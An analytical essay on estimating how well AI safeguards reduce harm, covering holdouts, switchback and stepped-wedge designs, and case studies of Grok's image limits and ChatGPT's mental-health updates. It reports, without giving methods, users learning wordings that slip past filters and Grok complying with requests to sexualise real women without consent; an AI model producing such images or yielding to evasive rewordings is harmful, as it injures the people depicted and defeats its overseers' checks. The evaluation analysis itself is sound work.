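Attackers who stay on a platform can learn to beat a safeguard, so an analyst should let its effect depend on the time since it came on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter cuts harm by 60% at first and that the cut has a half-life of four weeks. After *k* weeks it is

60% × 0.5^(*k*/4),

which is 30% after four weeks and 15% after eight. A model with one constant effect would give an average that depends mainly on how long the log runs. If harm without the filter stays level, the average cut is about 32% over the first eight weeks and 13% over the first half-year.

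The simulation counts the weeks since the filter came on and applies the effect for that week. The company can then compare strategies that include updates. If each update restores the full 60%, updating the filter every four weeks gives an average cut of about 43%. But switching the filter off for a month may not restore anything, because users will still know the wordings that get past it, so the count may need to start when the filter was first switched on or last updated.

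To estimate how quickly an effect fades, the company needs several activations or updates at different times. With only one, a fading effect looks the same as a growing threat. Suppose harm was 100 cases a week before the filter, 40 just after it and 70 four weeks later. The filter's effect may have shrunk from a 60% cut to 30% if harm without it would have stayed at 100, or it may still be 60% if harm without it would have risen to 175. Fading can also be missing from the log if attackers' new wordings escape both the detector and the filter.

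Effects can also change direction. On Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" were slightly below the synthetic control until mid-June 2025 and then rose sharply until mid-July. An evaluation that ended in early June would have suggested a small success. A developer could report effects separately for each length of time since a safeguard was switched on, as Callaway and Li do for policies.

### New versions and bundles

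A company that updates its filter every few weeks has no single filter to evaluate. It can estimate the effect of one version if that version ran long enough and there was a comparable period without it. Otherwise it can estimate the effect of running the filter as it did, updates included, compared with having no filter. That strategy is well defined, and the estimate shows whether the whole effort reduced harm. It doesn't show which version worked, and it predicts future results only if later updates are about as good as past ones. Parikh and colleagues also point out that generative AI adapts to each user, so even one version of a system may not be the same treatment for everyone.

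Another approach is to measure each version's strength. Bonvini and colleagues chose mobility as their treatment instead of the many government policies meant to reduce it. Similarly, a company could run the same set of harmful test requests through every version of its filter and treat the share blocked as a dose. Versions that block 70% and 90% then contribute to one estimate. The analyst has to assume that two versions with the same score would have the same effect on real users, which becomes less plausible as attackers move away from the wordings in the test.

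Bundles of safeguards are harder to evaluate. If a filter, a usage limit and a round of bans all begin in the same week, the log has no weeks with one but not the others. This is a failure of overlap, so the company can estimate only their combined effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro accepted this limit when they treated the new law and the closure of MrDeepfakes as one "compound intervention".

Comparison with a place that adopted only some of the measures in a bundle can sometimes help isolate the effect of the others. US states often closed schools and businesses at about the same time as they told people to stay at home. Callaway and Li therefore compared counties in Arkansas and Iowa, which never issued a stay-at-home order, with similar counties in neighbouring states that did, choosing states with a similar mix and timing of other policies. A developer could make this kind of comparison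 if it had introduced a filter in two countries but a usage limit in only one. If OpenAI's October safeguards against violence all start in the same week for the same users, the company will be able to measure only their combined effect from its log.

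## Rollouts that make the effect measurable

Most of the biases described so far arise because a safeguard comes on in response to harm, or to staff's reading of it. A developer can avoid many of them by randomising part of the decision. Accounts or weeks with the safeguard then differ from the others only by chance, and the analyst knows the probability of each decision instead of estimating it from the log. The developer has to plan this before the safeguard comes on, and can randomise accounts, thresholds, weeks or regions.

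### A random group that waits

In a *random holdout*, the company switches the safeguard on for all but a small, randomly chosen share of accounts, say 5%. It compares harm in the two groups over the same weeks, then switches the safeguard on for the remaining 5%. If the safeguard applies only to accounts that reach a threshold, the company chooses the holdout from those accounts. Regression to the mean, steady growth and passing crazes affect both groups alike, so they don't bias the comparison.

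A holdout would have supplied the missing value *x* in the two-period example with the exact rule, where every flagged account had the safeguard. Suppose the company had left the safeguard off for a random 5% of the 300 flagged accounts that started without it. Those 15 accounts would average about 20 cases, which is the estimate of *x*. Average harm is then 13.6 cases per account under "never on" and 7.6 under the rule, so the rule prevents 6.0 cases per account. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 15 accounts, but no estimate was possible from the original log.

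Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe tests its fraud filter, which scores every payment and blocks those above a limit. In his made-up figures, 100,000 payments score above the limit and Stripe lets a random 5% through. Of those 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through stands for 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Manapat recommends letting through a smaller share of payments as the score rises, because the filter is least certain near the limit and fraud costs money. The analyst then weights each payment let through by the inverse of its probability of being let through. The highest-scoring payments get very large weights, which make the estimates for those scores unstable.

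An estimate from a holdout is still biased if harm moves between groups, for example when a fraudster whose payment Stripe has blocked tries another card. The two groups may also have different detection rates unless the company runs the same detector on both. A two-week holdout can't show what the safeguard achieves after two months, when users have had time to learn its weaknesses.

### A random threshold within a band

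If the company doesn't want to leave its highest-scoring accounts unrestricted, it can randomise only near the limit. Suppose its rule restricts accounts at a risk score of 50. It could instead give each account a secret limit, drawn at random between 40 and 60. An account scoring 45 then has a 25% chance of getting the safeguard, and one scoring 55 has a 75% chance. The safeguard still applies to every account above 60 and to none below 40. The analyst compares accounts that have the same score but different limits. The company should draw each account's limit only once. If it drew a new one every week, an account that stayed at 45 would have a 68% chance of being restricted within four weeks, instead of 25%.

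Statisticians call this a *tie-breaker design*. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces it to a 1969 paper by Campbell, in which a lottery decided between people with identical scores. Unlike regression discontinuity, it measures the effect across a whole band of scores, and users can't keep their scores just below a limit they don't know.

Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate how much precision the lottery adds. In their simplest model, scores are evenly spread, half the subjects get the treatment, and outcomes follow one straight line with it and another without it. If the lottery covers a share Δ of subjects in the middle, the design is

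1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a fixed threshold, which means it needs that many times fewer subjects for the same precision. Randomising the middle fifth gives a factor of only 1.24, the middle half gives 2.3, and a full experiment gives 4. The main reason to use a narrow band is therefore that it relies less on assumptions about how harm changes with the score. It still can't show what the safeguard does for an account scoring 90.

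Owen and Varian mention a case in which such a design might have helped. In a Scottish experiment on milk and children's health, which the statistician known as Student described in 1931, some schools gave the milk to the pupils they thought needed it most. That may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the comparison between pupils who got milk and those who didn't.

### Switching the whole platform on and off

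When users share tricks, any comparison between accounts can mislead. A *switchback experiment* treats the whole platform as one unit and randomises time instead:

1. Divide the test period into blocks of equal length.
2. Toss a coin before each block to decide whether the safeguard is on for everyone.
3. Discard the start of each block, while the effects of the previous block wear off.
4. Compare harm in the rest of the "on" blocks with harm in the rest of the "off" blocks.

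*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new pricing method. If only some drivers get the new prices, their behaviour changes business for the others, so the company switches the whole city between the old and new methods. Choosing the method for each period by coin flip also prevents confounding by indication, because the choice doesn't depend on current conditions.

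The main remaining bias is *carryover*, the effect of one block on the next. Bojinov and colleagues note that the effect of surge pricing usually fades within an hour or two, so a two-week test, which contains 336 hours, has room for many blocks. Carryover lasts longer for misuse. In the earlier invented model of a single platform, the filter lowers harm by 15 cases per 100,000 conversations in its first week and by 37.5 in the long run. Switching the filter on or off by a coin toss each week, and discarding no weeks, would give an estimate of 15. Using four-week blocks and discarding the first three weeks of each would give 32.6, but a year contains only 13 such blocks.

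With so few blocks, the estimate is imprecise, which Bojinov and colleagues list among the main difficulties of the design. But their test for an effect doesn't require a model of how harm develops. It calculates the difference that every other possible sequence of coin tosses would have produced if the safeguard did nothing, then checks whether the observed difference is unusually large. The comparison will still exaggerate the filter's effect if people notice that it is sometimes off and save their requests for those weeks.

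### Regions or products in random order

Many companies introduce a safeguard gradually anyway, and they can randomize the order in which regions or products receive it. Medical researchers call this a *stepped wedge trial*. It stops managers from choosing to start where harm is worst, and it keeps users who influence each other in the same group as long as they live in the same region.

The analyst has to compare regions within the same week, because the safeguard spreads as time passes. In an invented example, harm is growing by 10 cases per 100,000 conversations a week in all four of a company's regions, and the safeguard prevents 20:

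| Week | Regions without the safeguard | Their harm rate | Regions with it | Their harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 3 | 60 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 4 | 70 |

Within each of weeks 2, 3 and 4, the rates with and without the safeguard differ by 20, which is the true effect. Averaged over all five weeks, both rates are 60, so the safeguard seems useless.

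But with only four regions, a local scam in one of them could change the result. Users can also pretend to be in another country. If the safeguard's effect fades, the later comparisons mix regions where it is new with regions where users have already learned to beat it.

### Running the filter silently

A company can first run a filter silently on live conversations, recording what the filter would have blocked but letting everything through. Staff then label random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations to estimate how much harm the filter would catch and how many harmless requests it would refuse. Each conversation serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter that the company built the filter after harm had risen. The silent period also gives the company a count of attempts from before activation, which companies often lack.

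Silent running can't show how people respond to a refusal, because nobody is refused. Some people would give up, and others would reword the request until it worked. The share of harmful requests that the filter flags may therefore be higher or lower than the share of harm it would prevent.

Anthropic used this method on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the filter flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. These figures measure how often users would have been refused, not how much harm the filter would have stopped. Anthropic used red teams to test the filter's strength. They made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one high-risk weakness.

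OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a related method, in which OpenAI removes the old model's reply from a past conversation and generates a new one with the model under test. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. A company could replay the same conversations with and without a safeguard. But OpenAI generates only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show what a refused user would try next.

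Other recent evaluations compare replies in prepared tests. OpenAI reported that giving ChatGPT summaries of safety-relevant context improved its rate of safe responses in internal tests by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) compares several placements of a filter, and no filter at all, on 1,250 labelled conversations. It deliberately uses a higher share of harmful conversations than a live platform would have, and cautions that its results do not estimate harm in everyday use. Neither set of results comes from randomly withholding the safeguard from some users.

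### How many conversations a test needs

For rare harm, the precision of a randomised test depends on the number of harmful events, not the number of conversations. Let *r* be the harm rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it, so a safeguard that halves harm has *r* = 0.5. Suppose the company wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and accepts a 5% chance of a false finding if the safeguard does nothing. With two groups of equal size, the number of events it needs in the untreated group is about

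(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*r*) ÷ (ln *r*)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The rest of the formula comes from the variance of the logarithm of the ratio between two counts. For *r* = 0.5, the formula gives 7.84 × 3 ÷ 0.48, or about 49 events. If harm occurs once per 100,000 conversations, the company needs about 4.9 million conversations in each group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a 20% cut, would require about 35 million conversations in each.

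A small holdout leaves fewer people without the safeguard. With 5% of accounts in the holdout, the treated group is 19 times as large, so its event rate is known much more precisely. The holdout then needs only about 18 events, or 1.8 million conversations, but the whole test needs 36 million conversations instead of 9.8 million. A company with a million conversations a week would wait 36 weeks for a result instead of 10.

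Large platforms can reach these numbers quickly unless the harm is extremely rare. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, which is an invented and surely low figure, a test of a safeguard that halves harm would take this long:

| Harm occurs once per | Conversations in each of two equal groups | Conversations in a 5% holdout | Duration with a 5% holdout |
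|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations | 4.9 million | 1.8 million | Less than a day |
| 10 million conversations | 490 million | 180 million | 4 weeks |
| 1 billion conversations | 49 billion | 18 billion | Nearly 8 years |

The test harms the same number of people in every row. The holdout must produce about 18 harmful events before the company can expect a clear result, and the safeguard would have prevented about 9 of them. With equal groups, the number it would have prevented rises to about 25. This may be acceptable when the events are spam messages, but no company should run the test when they are deaths, however large its platform.

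These sample sizes also assume that events are independent and that the log contains no false alarms. If each harmful user causes five events, each group needs 49 such users, or 245 events in 24.5 million conversations. If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, comparing raw flags would take even more, about 630 million conversations per group. Human reviewers could bring this back to 4.9 million by checking about 5,000 flags in each group, ideally without knowing which group a conversation came from.

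Real rates of harm can be high enough for a test. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages (1 in 10,000) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sign of distress is not itself a harm caused by ChatGPT, but if one in ten replies to these messages were harmful (again an invented figure), the rate of harm would be the 1 in 100,000 used above.

Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem for the rarest and most severe harms either. OpenAI did not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and leaves such failures to red teams and targeted tests. A company can instead count a more common step on the way to the harm, such as detailed answers to questions about making weapons. It then has to assume that fewer such answers would mean fewer attacks.

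### The objection to withholding a safeguard

A holdout leaves people exposed to harm that the company might have prevented. In *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, Carville (2026) describes a confidential TikTok document about a test on a random 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people. For these users, TikTok had switched off a safeguard meant to stop its algorithm from showing one harmful video after another. Chase Nasca, 16, entered the test in January 2022 and died by suicide within a month. According to the document, the protection "did not take effect on this user by design". TikTok had chosen to leave him without the safeguard, though his death alone can't show whether it would have saved him.

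In August 2026, two U.S. senators wrote to TikTok about the test. They accepted that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but objected that the test included minors and that TikTok seemed preoccupied with whether the safeguard would reduce use of the app. They also asked whether the company had assessed the risks beforehand.

In a lawsuit, New York claims that TikTok deceived thousands of users who tried to reset their recommendations, giving them a version of the reset tool that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations. A company can test such a tool without deceiving anyone by offering it to some users later than others.

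Medical researchers justify withholding a treatment by *equipoise*, which is genuine doubt about whether the treatment is better than the alternative. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* extends this to cases where a drug certainly works but researchers don't know whether a way of delivering it will work in a particular setting. A filter that has passed laboratory tests is in a similar position, since real users may get around it. Equipoise doesn't justify withholding the filter if the company is already confident that it prevents serious harm, or if the company's only real doubt is about the cost to its business.

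Promising everyone the safeguard eventually is a weaker defence. *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* found that 13 of 31 articles on such trials justified the design partly in this way, while also stating a prior belief that the treatment was beneficial. It argues that if depriving people of an effective treatment is wrong, delaying it must be justified too. A company can justify a delay if it can't reach everyone at once, for example because it has too few reviewers, and a lottery is then a fair way to decide who waits.

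The company can also keep the safeguard on for every account above the limit and randomly extend it to some accounts below, so that no one loses protection. This doesn't show what the existing rule achieves, because it measures the effect only on accounts the rule doesn't cover. In the two-period example, the second month's safeguard prevents 10 cases per flagged account and only 2 per unflagged one. Extending the safeguard also restricts people who have given the company less reason to restrict them. And if the results show a large benefit, the company can no longer claim to be unsure whether the safeguard would help the accounts it left out.

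Testing on milder harms limits the damage and may be all a company needs for spam or crude insults. But the result may not carry over to severe harm, because someone planning an attack may try much harder to get around a filter than someone sending spam.

A third safeguard for the test's subjects is a rule for stopping early, set in advance and applied by people who don't depend on the product's success. The START trial of HIV drugs had an independent monitoring board for this purpose. The rule has to account for repeated checks, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% significance level raises the chance of a false finding to about 14%. Tests that stop early because of a striking result also tend to exaggerate the effect. For severe harm, a stopping rule is too late, because it can be triggered only after people have been hurt.

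Consent from the chatbot's users is not always enough either, because the victims of a fraudulent email are usually other people, who can't agree to take part. For safeguards against violence, suicide or child abuse, these replies seem too weak to justify a holdout among people known to be at high risk. A company could still randomise milder measures near the limit, exclude minors, and let staff protect anyone who appears to be in danger, as long as they record each case.

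### What to record

Random assignment is of little use if the company doesn't record it. Stripe's log, as Manapat describes it, keeps each payment's score, its probability of going through, what the filter would normally have done and what it actually did. *Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) proposes "intervention logs" for software changes in general. These record what changed, when and where, what else changed at the time, and which outcomes the team expected to affect. In the paper's example, engineers credit a new release with making a service faster, but an increase in server capacity during the same hour may have been the cause.

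For an AI safeguard, an entry for one account might look like this (all details are invented):

| Field | Example | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Pause accounts at a secret limit between 40 and 60 | Shows what the company meant to do |
| Value that triggered it | Risk score of 53, as staff saw it | Identifies comparable accounts |
| Probability of activation | 65% | Supplies the weight |
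| Time on and off | On April 7 at 14:10, off April 14 at 09:30 | Shows when the account had the safeguard |
| Override and reason | Reviewer ended the pause early because someone had stolen the user's password | Separates staff judgement from chance |
| Safeguard version | Account pause, version 3 | Defines what "on" meant |
| Detector version and changes | Version 12, replaced by 13 on April 10 | Reveals shifts in the detection rate |
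| Traffic | 41 conversations that week | Supplies the measure of use |
| Other changes | New AI model on April 9 | Reveals competing explanations |

The company needs the same entries for accounts that reached the band but did not get the safeguard. A log that starts when a safeguard comes on leaves out the accounts that the lottery selected for comparison.

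## Two published cases: Grok's image limits and ChatGPT's mental-health update

Enough data has been published on two safeguards to show these problems in practice. In January 2026 the social network X and its owner xAI limited image editing by the chatbot Grok. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress. Outsiders could count some of the harm from Grok because it posted its images in public, but nearly everything known about the ChatGPT case comes from OpenAI's own measurements.

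### Grok's surge and the limits that followed

Grok has a public account on X, where users can reply to a photo and ask the account to alter it. Grok then posts the new image publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31, 2025, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, and users had often asked it to undress real women.

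Press reports placed the peak in requests on January 2. On January 8–9, X limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. On January 14, according to the German broadcaster DW, it announced wider limits on images of real people in revealing clothing, which applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it was blocking such images in countries where they are illegal. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still made images for non-subscribers after the first limit.

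### Whether the surge was already fading

Because the counts are so large, chance explains almost none of the rise, and regression to the mean is a minor concern. A more serious concern is that the craze may have peaked before the limit took effect. If interest was falling from January 2, part of the drop after January 8 would have happened without the limit, and a before-and-after comparison would overstate the limit's effect.

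A daily count of images would show how much, but none seems to be public. The totals still narrow the possibilities. A chart caption in a reprint of the same article, *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, gives a peak of nearly 600,000 images a day, and the average over the nine days was about 490,000. If the account posted 600,000 images on each of the first three days and the number then fell by an equal amount every day, it must still have been posting about 314,000 on January 8 for the total to reach 4.4 million. Volume could therefore have nearly halved before the first limit. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached zero by about January 15 without any limit.

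But the same totals also fit a surge that took two days to build and was still near its peak on January 8. In that case, there was no decline to attribute to the limit.

Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports another count, in which the researcher Genevieve Oh monitored the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 85% of its output. TechSpot dates this to January 5–6. Oh's count implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, less than a third of the reported peak. If volume had stayed that low from January 6 to 8, the other six days would have had to average about 640,000, which is above the peak. The two counts probably covered different sets of posts, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

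The safeguard's start date is also uncertain. On January 6, the detection company Copyleaks noted in its *Follow-Up* (2026) that X already appeared to be limiting certain prompts. If so, the safeguard was partly active in the last days before the announced limit, and using those days as the baseline would make it look less effective than it was.

### A fall from half to under a tenth

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that the account had generated between December 25 and January 1. An AI model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% by January 13–14 and concludes that X had probably put some safeguards in place.

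That conclusion is plausible, since sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a fall in two weeks. But the figures don't show which measure was responsible. The second sample dates from just before or during the announcement of the wider limits, and the mix of users had changed. Verified users made 22% of the images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterwards.

An invented example shows how much the mix of users could matter. If 8% of verified users' images and 62% of everyone else's had shown minimal attire, for an overall share of 50%, removing everyone else would have cut the share to 8%, even if Grok treated verified users exactly as before. If both groups had made such images equally often, the change of users would explain none of the fall. Ashley St. Clair, one of the women targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified, so at least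 some verified users took part. AI Forensics could check how much the change of users mattered by splitting its first sample into verified and other users. Splitting it by day would also show whether the share was already near half before Musk's post. If it was, a return to ordinary use could not explain a fall to under 10%.

A share can also understate what a limit achieved, because it doesn't reflect a drop in the total number of images. If verified users went on making as many images as before, the total would have fallen by 78%, and the number of images showing minimal attire by at least 96%.

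On the other hand, some harm may have shifted to images the definition doesn't cover. Conger and colleagues found that after the wider limits took effect, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A classifier built to detect underwear and bikinis may miss those images, which were also made without the women's consent.

Harm may also have moved to the app and website, where most images are private. CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse, reports in *Grok'd* that in January its staff could use the website without logging in. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It published no comparable figure from before the limits, so it is unknown how much harm moved, if any.

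Later tests have the same gap. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters prompted Grok after the limits took effect. Grok sometimes complied even when they said the people pictured did not consent. This proves the safeguards were incomplete, but the reporters had not tried the same prompts in December. In June, researchers told WIRED that filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undress" images of real people. The IBTimes UK account of their remarks also mentions a noticeable decline on X. That decline is real evidence, but some or all of it might have come from a loss of interest that would have happened without the filters.

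### Why 65% in January and 3% in March are not a trend

In January, estimates of the share of Grok's images that were sexualised ran from 41% upwards. A later study arrived at about 3%. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27 and analysed 50,041 in which it had produced an image. It would be easy to set the two results side by side and conclude that X's limits had cut the harm by more than 90%. But each team counted something different:

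| Source | Dates | What counted | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | Sexualised images of women | 525,000 images | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 – January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 20,000 images | 65% |
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53% |
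| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 – March 27 | The user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied | 50,041 conversations | 3% |

The first three rows overlap in time, so most of the difference between them must come from definitions and methods. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual. They describe their estimate as conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, also included images of men and children.

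Fontana and colleagues set a much stricter test. They would not count an image of an invented woman in a bikini, which the Center would, or a revealing image that the user had not explicitly requested. Their unit is a conversation, which may contain several images. They also sampled differently, using ten accounts that visited Grok's page of replies at random times of day and saved the 20 or so most recent conversations each time.

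The paper's own figure has some room for error. Software flagged 2,643 conversations, and one reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all the conversations studied. Leaving out 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. In a check of 200 conversations, the software missed very few real cases, but half of those 200 came from the small group it had flagged. If it missed just 1 in 100 of the 47,398 conversations it had not flagged, the true share would be 4.0%. Another 1,436 conversations had images that were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those had been real cases, the confirmed share would be 5.8%.

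None of these corrections comes close to 41%, but the comparison still fails. Fontana and colleagues note that they can't tell whether abuse had gone up or down, because all their data come from after the limits. A fairer comparison would apply their definition to the requests and images from late December. The researchers would still have drawn the two samples differently, but a difference in definitions would no longer account for the gap.

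The results also bear on what kind of safeguard to evaluate. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If X had banned them beforehand, and they hadn't returned under other names, the share would have been about 2.4% instead of 3.05%. Limits on content have to cover more than bikinis. Requests to swap clothes for swimwear made up only 5% of cases, while 54% involved some other change to a sexualised outfit or a bikini.

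### Data for a sound estimate of Grok's limits

X could supply most of what an analyst needs:

- daily counts of image requests, refusals and completed images from early December to the end of February, separately for paying and non-paying users;
- the time of every change to Grok's filters, including unannounced ones, and the countries where X blocked images by location;
- a random sample of requests and images from each week, scored with one definition and one detector;
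- the same records for the app and website, with accounts linked across all three;
- the date on which each paying user subscribed.

For about five days, the first limit applied only to non-paying users. Paying users' requests over those days could show how non-paying users' interest would have changed without the limit, if interest was fading at the same rate in both groups. The comparison would need subscription dates to exclude people who subscribed in order to keep making images. Blocking by location allows a second comparison, between countries, although users can disguise where they are.

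Outside researchers are unlikely to get these records soon. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025, and X refused. Regulators have more power. Companies must by law answer information requests from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, accurately and completely. Ofcom opened a case on January 12, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The European Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents and data on Grok, but only until the end of 2026.

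### Three measurements of ChatGPT's update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version trained to recognise distress and guide people towards help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for three kinds of conversation. A response is "undesired" if it doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's written guidelines for such conversations.

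| Measurement | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired responses in real use | August 15 version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |
| Undesired responses as judged by clinicians, on difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Compliant responses in an automated test | Previous GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

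The rows have different baselines, so a reader can't combine them. OpenAI measured the 39% and 65% falls in the first column on different conversations, so they don't show how the August version compares with the older GPT-4o. Only if the conversations and graders were the same would they imply that the August version gave about 74% more undesired responses (0.61 ÷ 0.35 = 1.74). The third row also counts good responses instead of bad ones. In its first column, failures dropped from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%.

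Disagreement between clinicians may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses. If each response had one right verdict and each clinician independently got it wrong 15% of the time, pairs would agree on about 75% of responses. If undesired responses truly fell from 50% to 10%, clinicians with that error rate would record a fall from 50% to 22%, so an 80% reduction would look like 56%. However, some disagreements will be real differences of opinion about good care, and no correction can remove those.

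The figures from real use are the most relevant but also the most affected by background change. The people who wrote to ChatGPT about distress in October may have differed from those who did so in August. OpenAI had also begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, which changes the mix of conversations each model handles. The 65% fall for suicide and self-harm covers the new model and additional safeguards together. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the percentages, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

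Such conversations are rare, and OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures them can change its figures substantially. If its detector or guidelines changed between the two periods, the rates would need to be adjusted for differences in detection, as incident-log counts would.

### What fixed conversations can show

The automated test gives both versions of the model the same conversations, so a difference in their scores can't come from who wrote to ChatGPT or what was in the news that week. This is a strong reason to trust the direction of the result.

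Neither a fixed test nor OpenAI's replayed conversations can show what the person would have done next. The test score measures the quality of responses rather than harm to users, because a response can follow every guideline without helping, and a poor response may do no damage.

OpenAI also deliberately chose difficult conversations and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If 1 in 100 real conversations about mental health were as hard as those in the test (an invented figure), and the model handled the rest equally well before and after the update, a rise from 27% to 92% on the test would mean better responses in 0.65% of real mental-health conversations.

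### Tests built from earlier failures

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can exaggerate later progress, much as a threshold rule can exaggerate a safeguard's effect by switching it on after unusually bad weeks.

Regression to the mean arises if testers choose a conversation because of one bad response and then count that response in the old model's score. Suppose a model responds badly to any conversation 20% of the time, at random. If testers keep only the conversations where it failed, it scores 0% on those responses. If they ran the same model on those conversations again, it would score about 80%.

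Collecting new responses from the old model removes this error. OpenAI probably did this, because it created the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests after the August version came out and then ran that version on them.

Generating new responses doesn't remove a related selection bias, which arises when the test conversations are ones the old model failed on. Suppose two models are equally good overall, each failing on 20% of conversations. Each model always fails on the same conversations, and the two sets of failures are independent. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% every time testers run it, while the new model scores 80%.

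Both errors depend on which model's failures supplied the test cases. If they came from the August version, the selection partly explains its score of 27%. The comparison between the two GPT-5 versions is fairer if the cases came from GPT-4o. OpenAI refers only to "existing models", so readers can't tell from the published account how much of the rise is real.

The older tests in the same document offer a partial check. On the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, failures fell by 90% and 95%. On two older tests for self-harm, which the update was also meant to improve, failures fell by 47% and 44%. Selection could explain this difference, but so could greater effort on the newer topics, where the August version had more room to improve. On the remaining nine tests, the change in failures ranged from a 58% fall to a 12% rise. The update very probably improved responses to people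 in distress, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than a jump from 27% to 92% suggests.

### The update of May 2026

OpenAI has since published figures for a further change, which trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Like the earlier results across several conversations, these figures come from internal tests of difficult cases, and OpenAI gave no rate for real use.

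The later figures don't continue the October series. A 50% improvement in safe responses could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts failures by three quarters, or from 20% to 30%, which cuts them by an eighth. OpenAI warned in October that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, because its guidelines and tools keep changing.

This update also includes the summaries of safety-relevant context mentioned earlier. ChatGPT uses them only where there is a serious concern, so comparing users who have summaries with users who don't would be confounded by indication.

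### Data for a sound estimate of ChatGPT's updates

To compare the quality of responses, OpenAI could draw a random sample of sensitive conversations from both periods and have the old and new models answer all of them. Random sampling would avoid choosing conversations because past responses had failed. The same clinicians could then grade both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. If OpenAI published the number of failures for each model and the rules for choosing the conversations, readers could calculate the improvement and its uncertainty.

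Measuring harm to users would take different records:

- which users received each update and when, with any random element in the order of the rollout;
- the other safeguards in force for each user, including transfers to a safer model;
- what happened afterwards, for example from follow-up surveys of users who had agreed to take part, whichever model had answered them;
- detector and guideline versions, with the original scores kept alongside any new ones.

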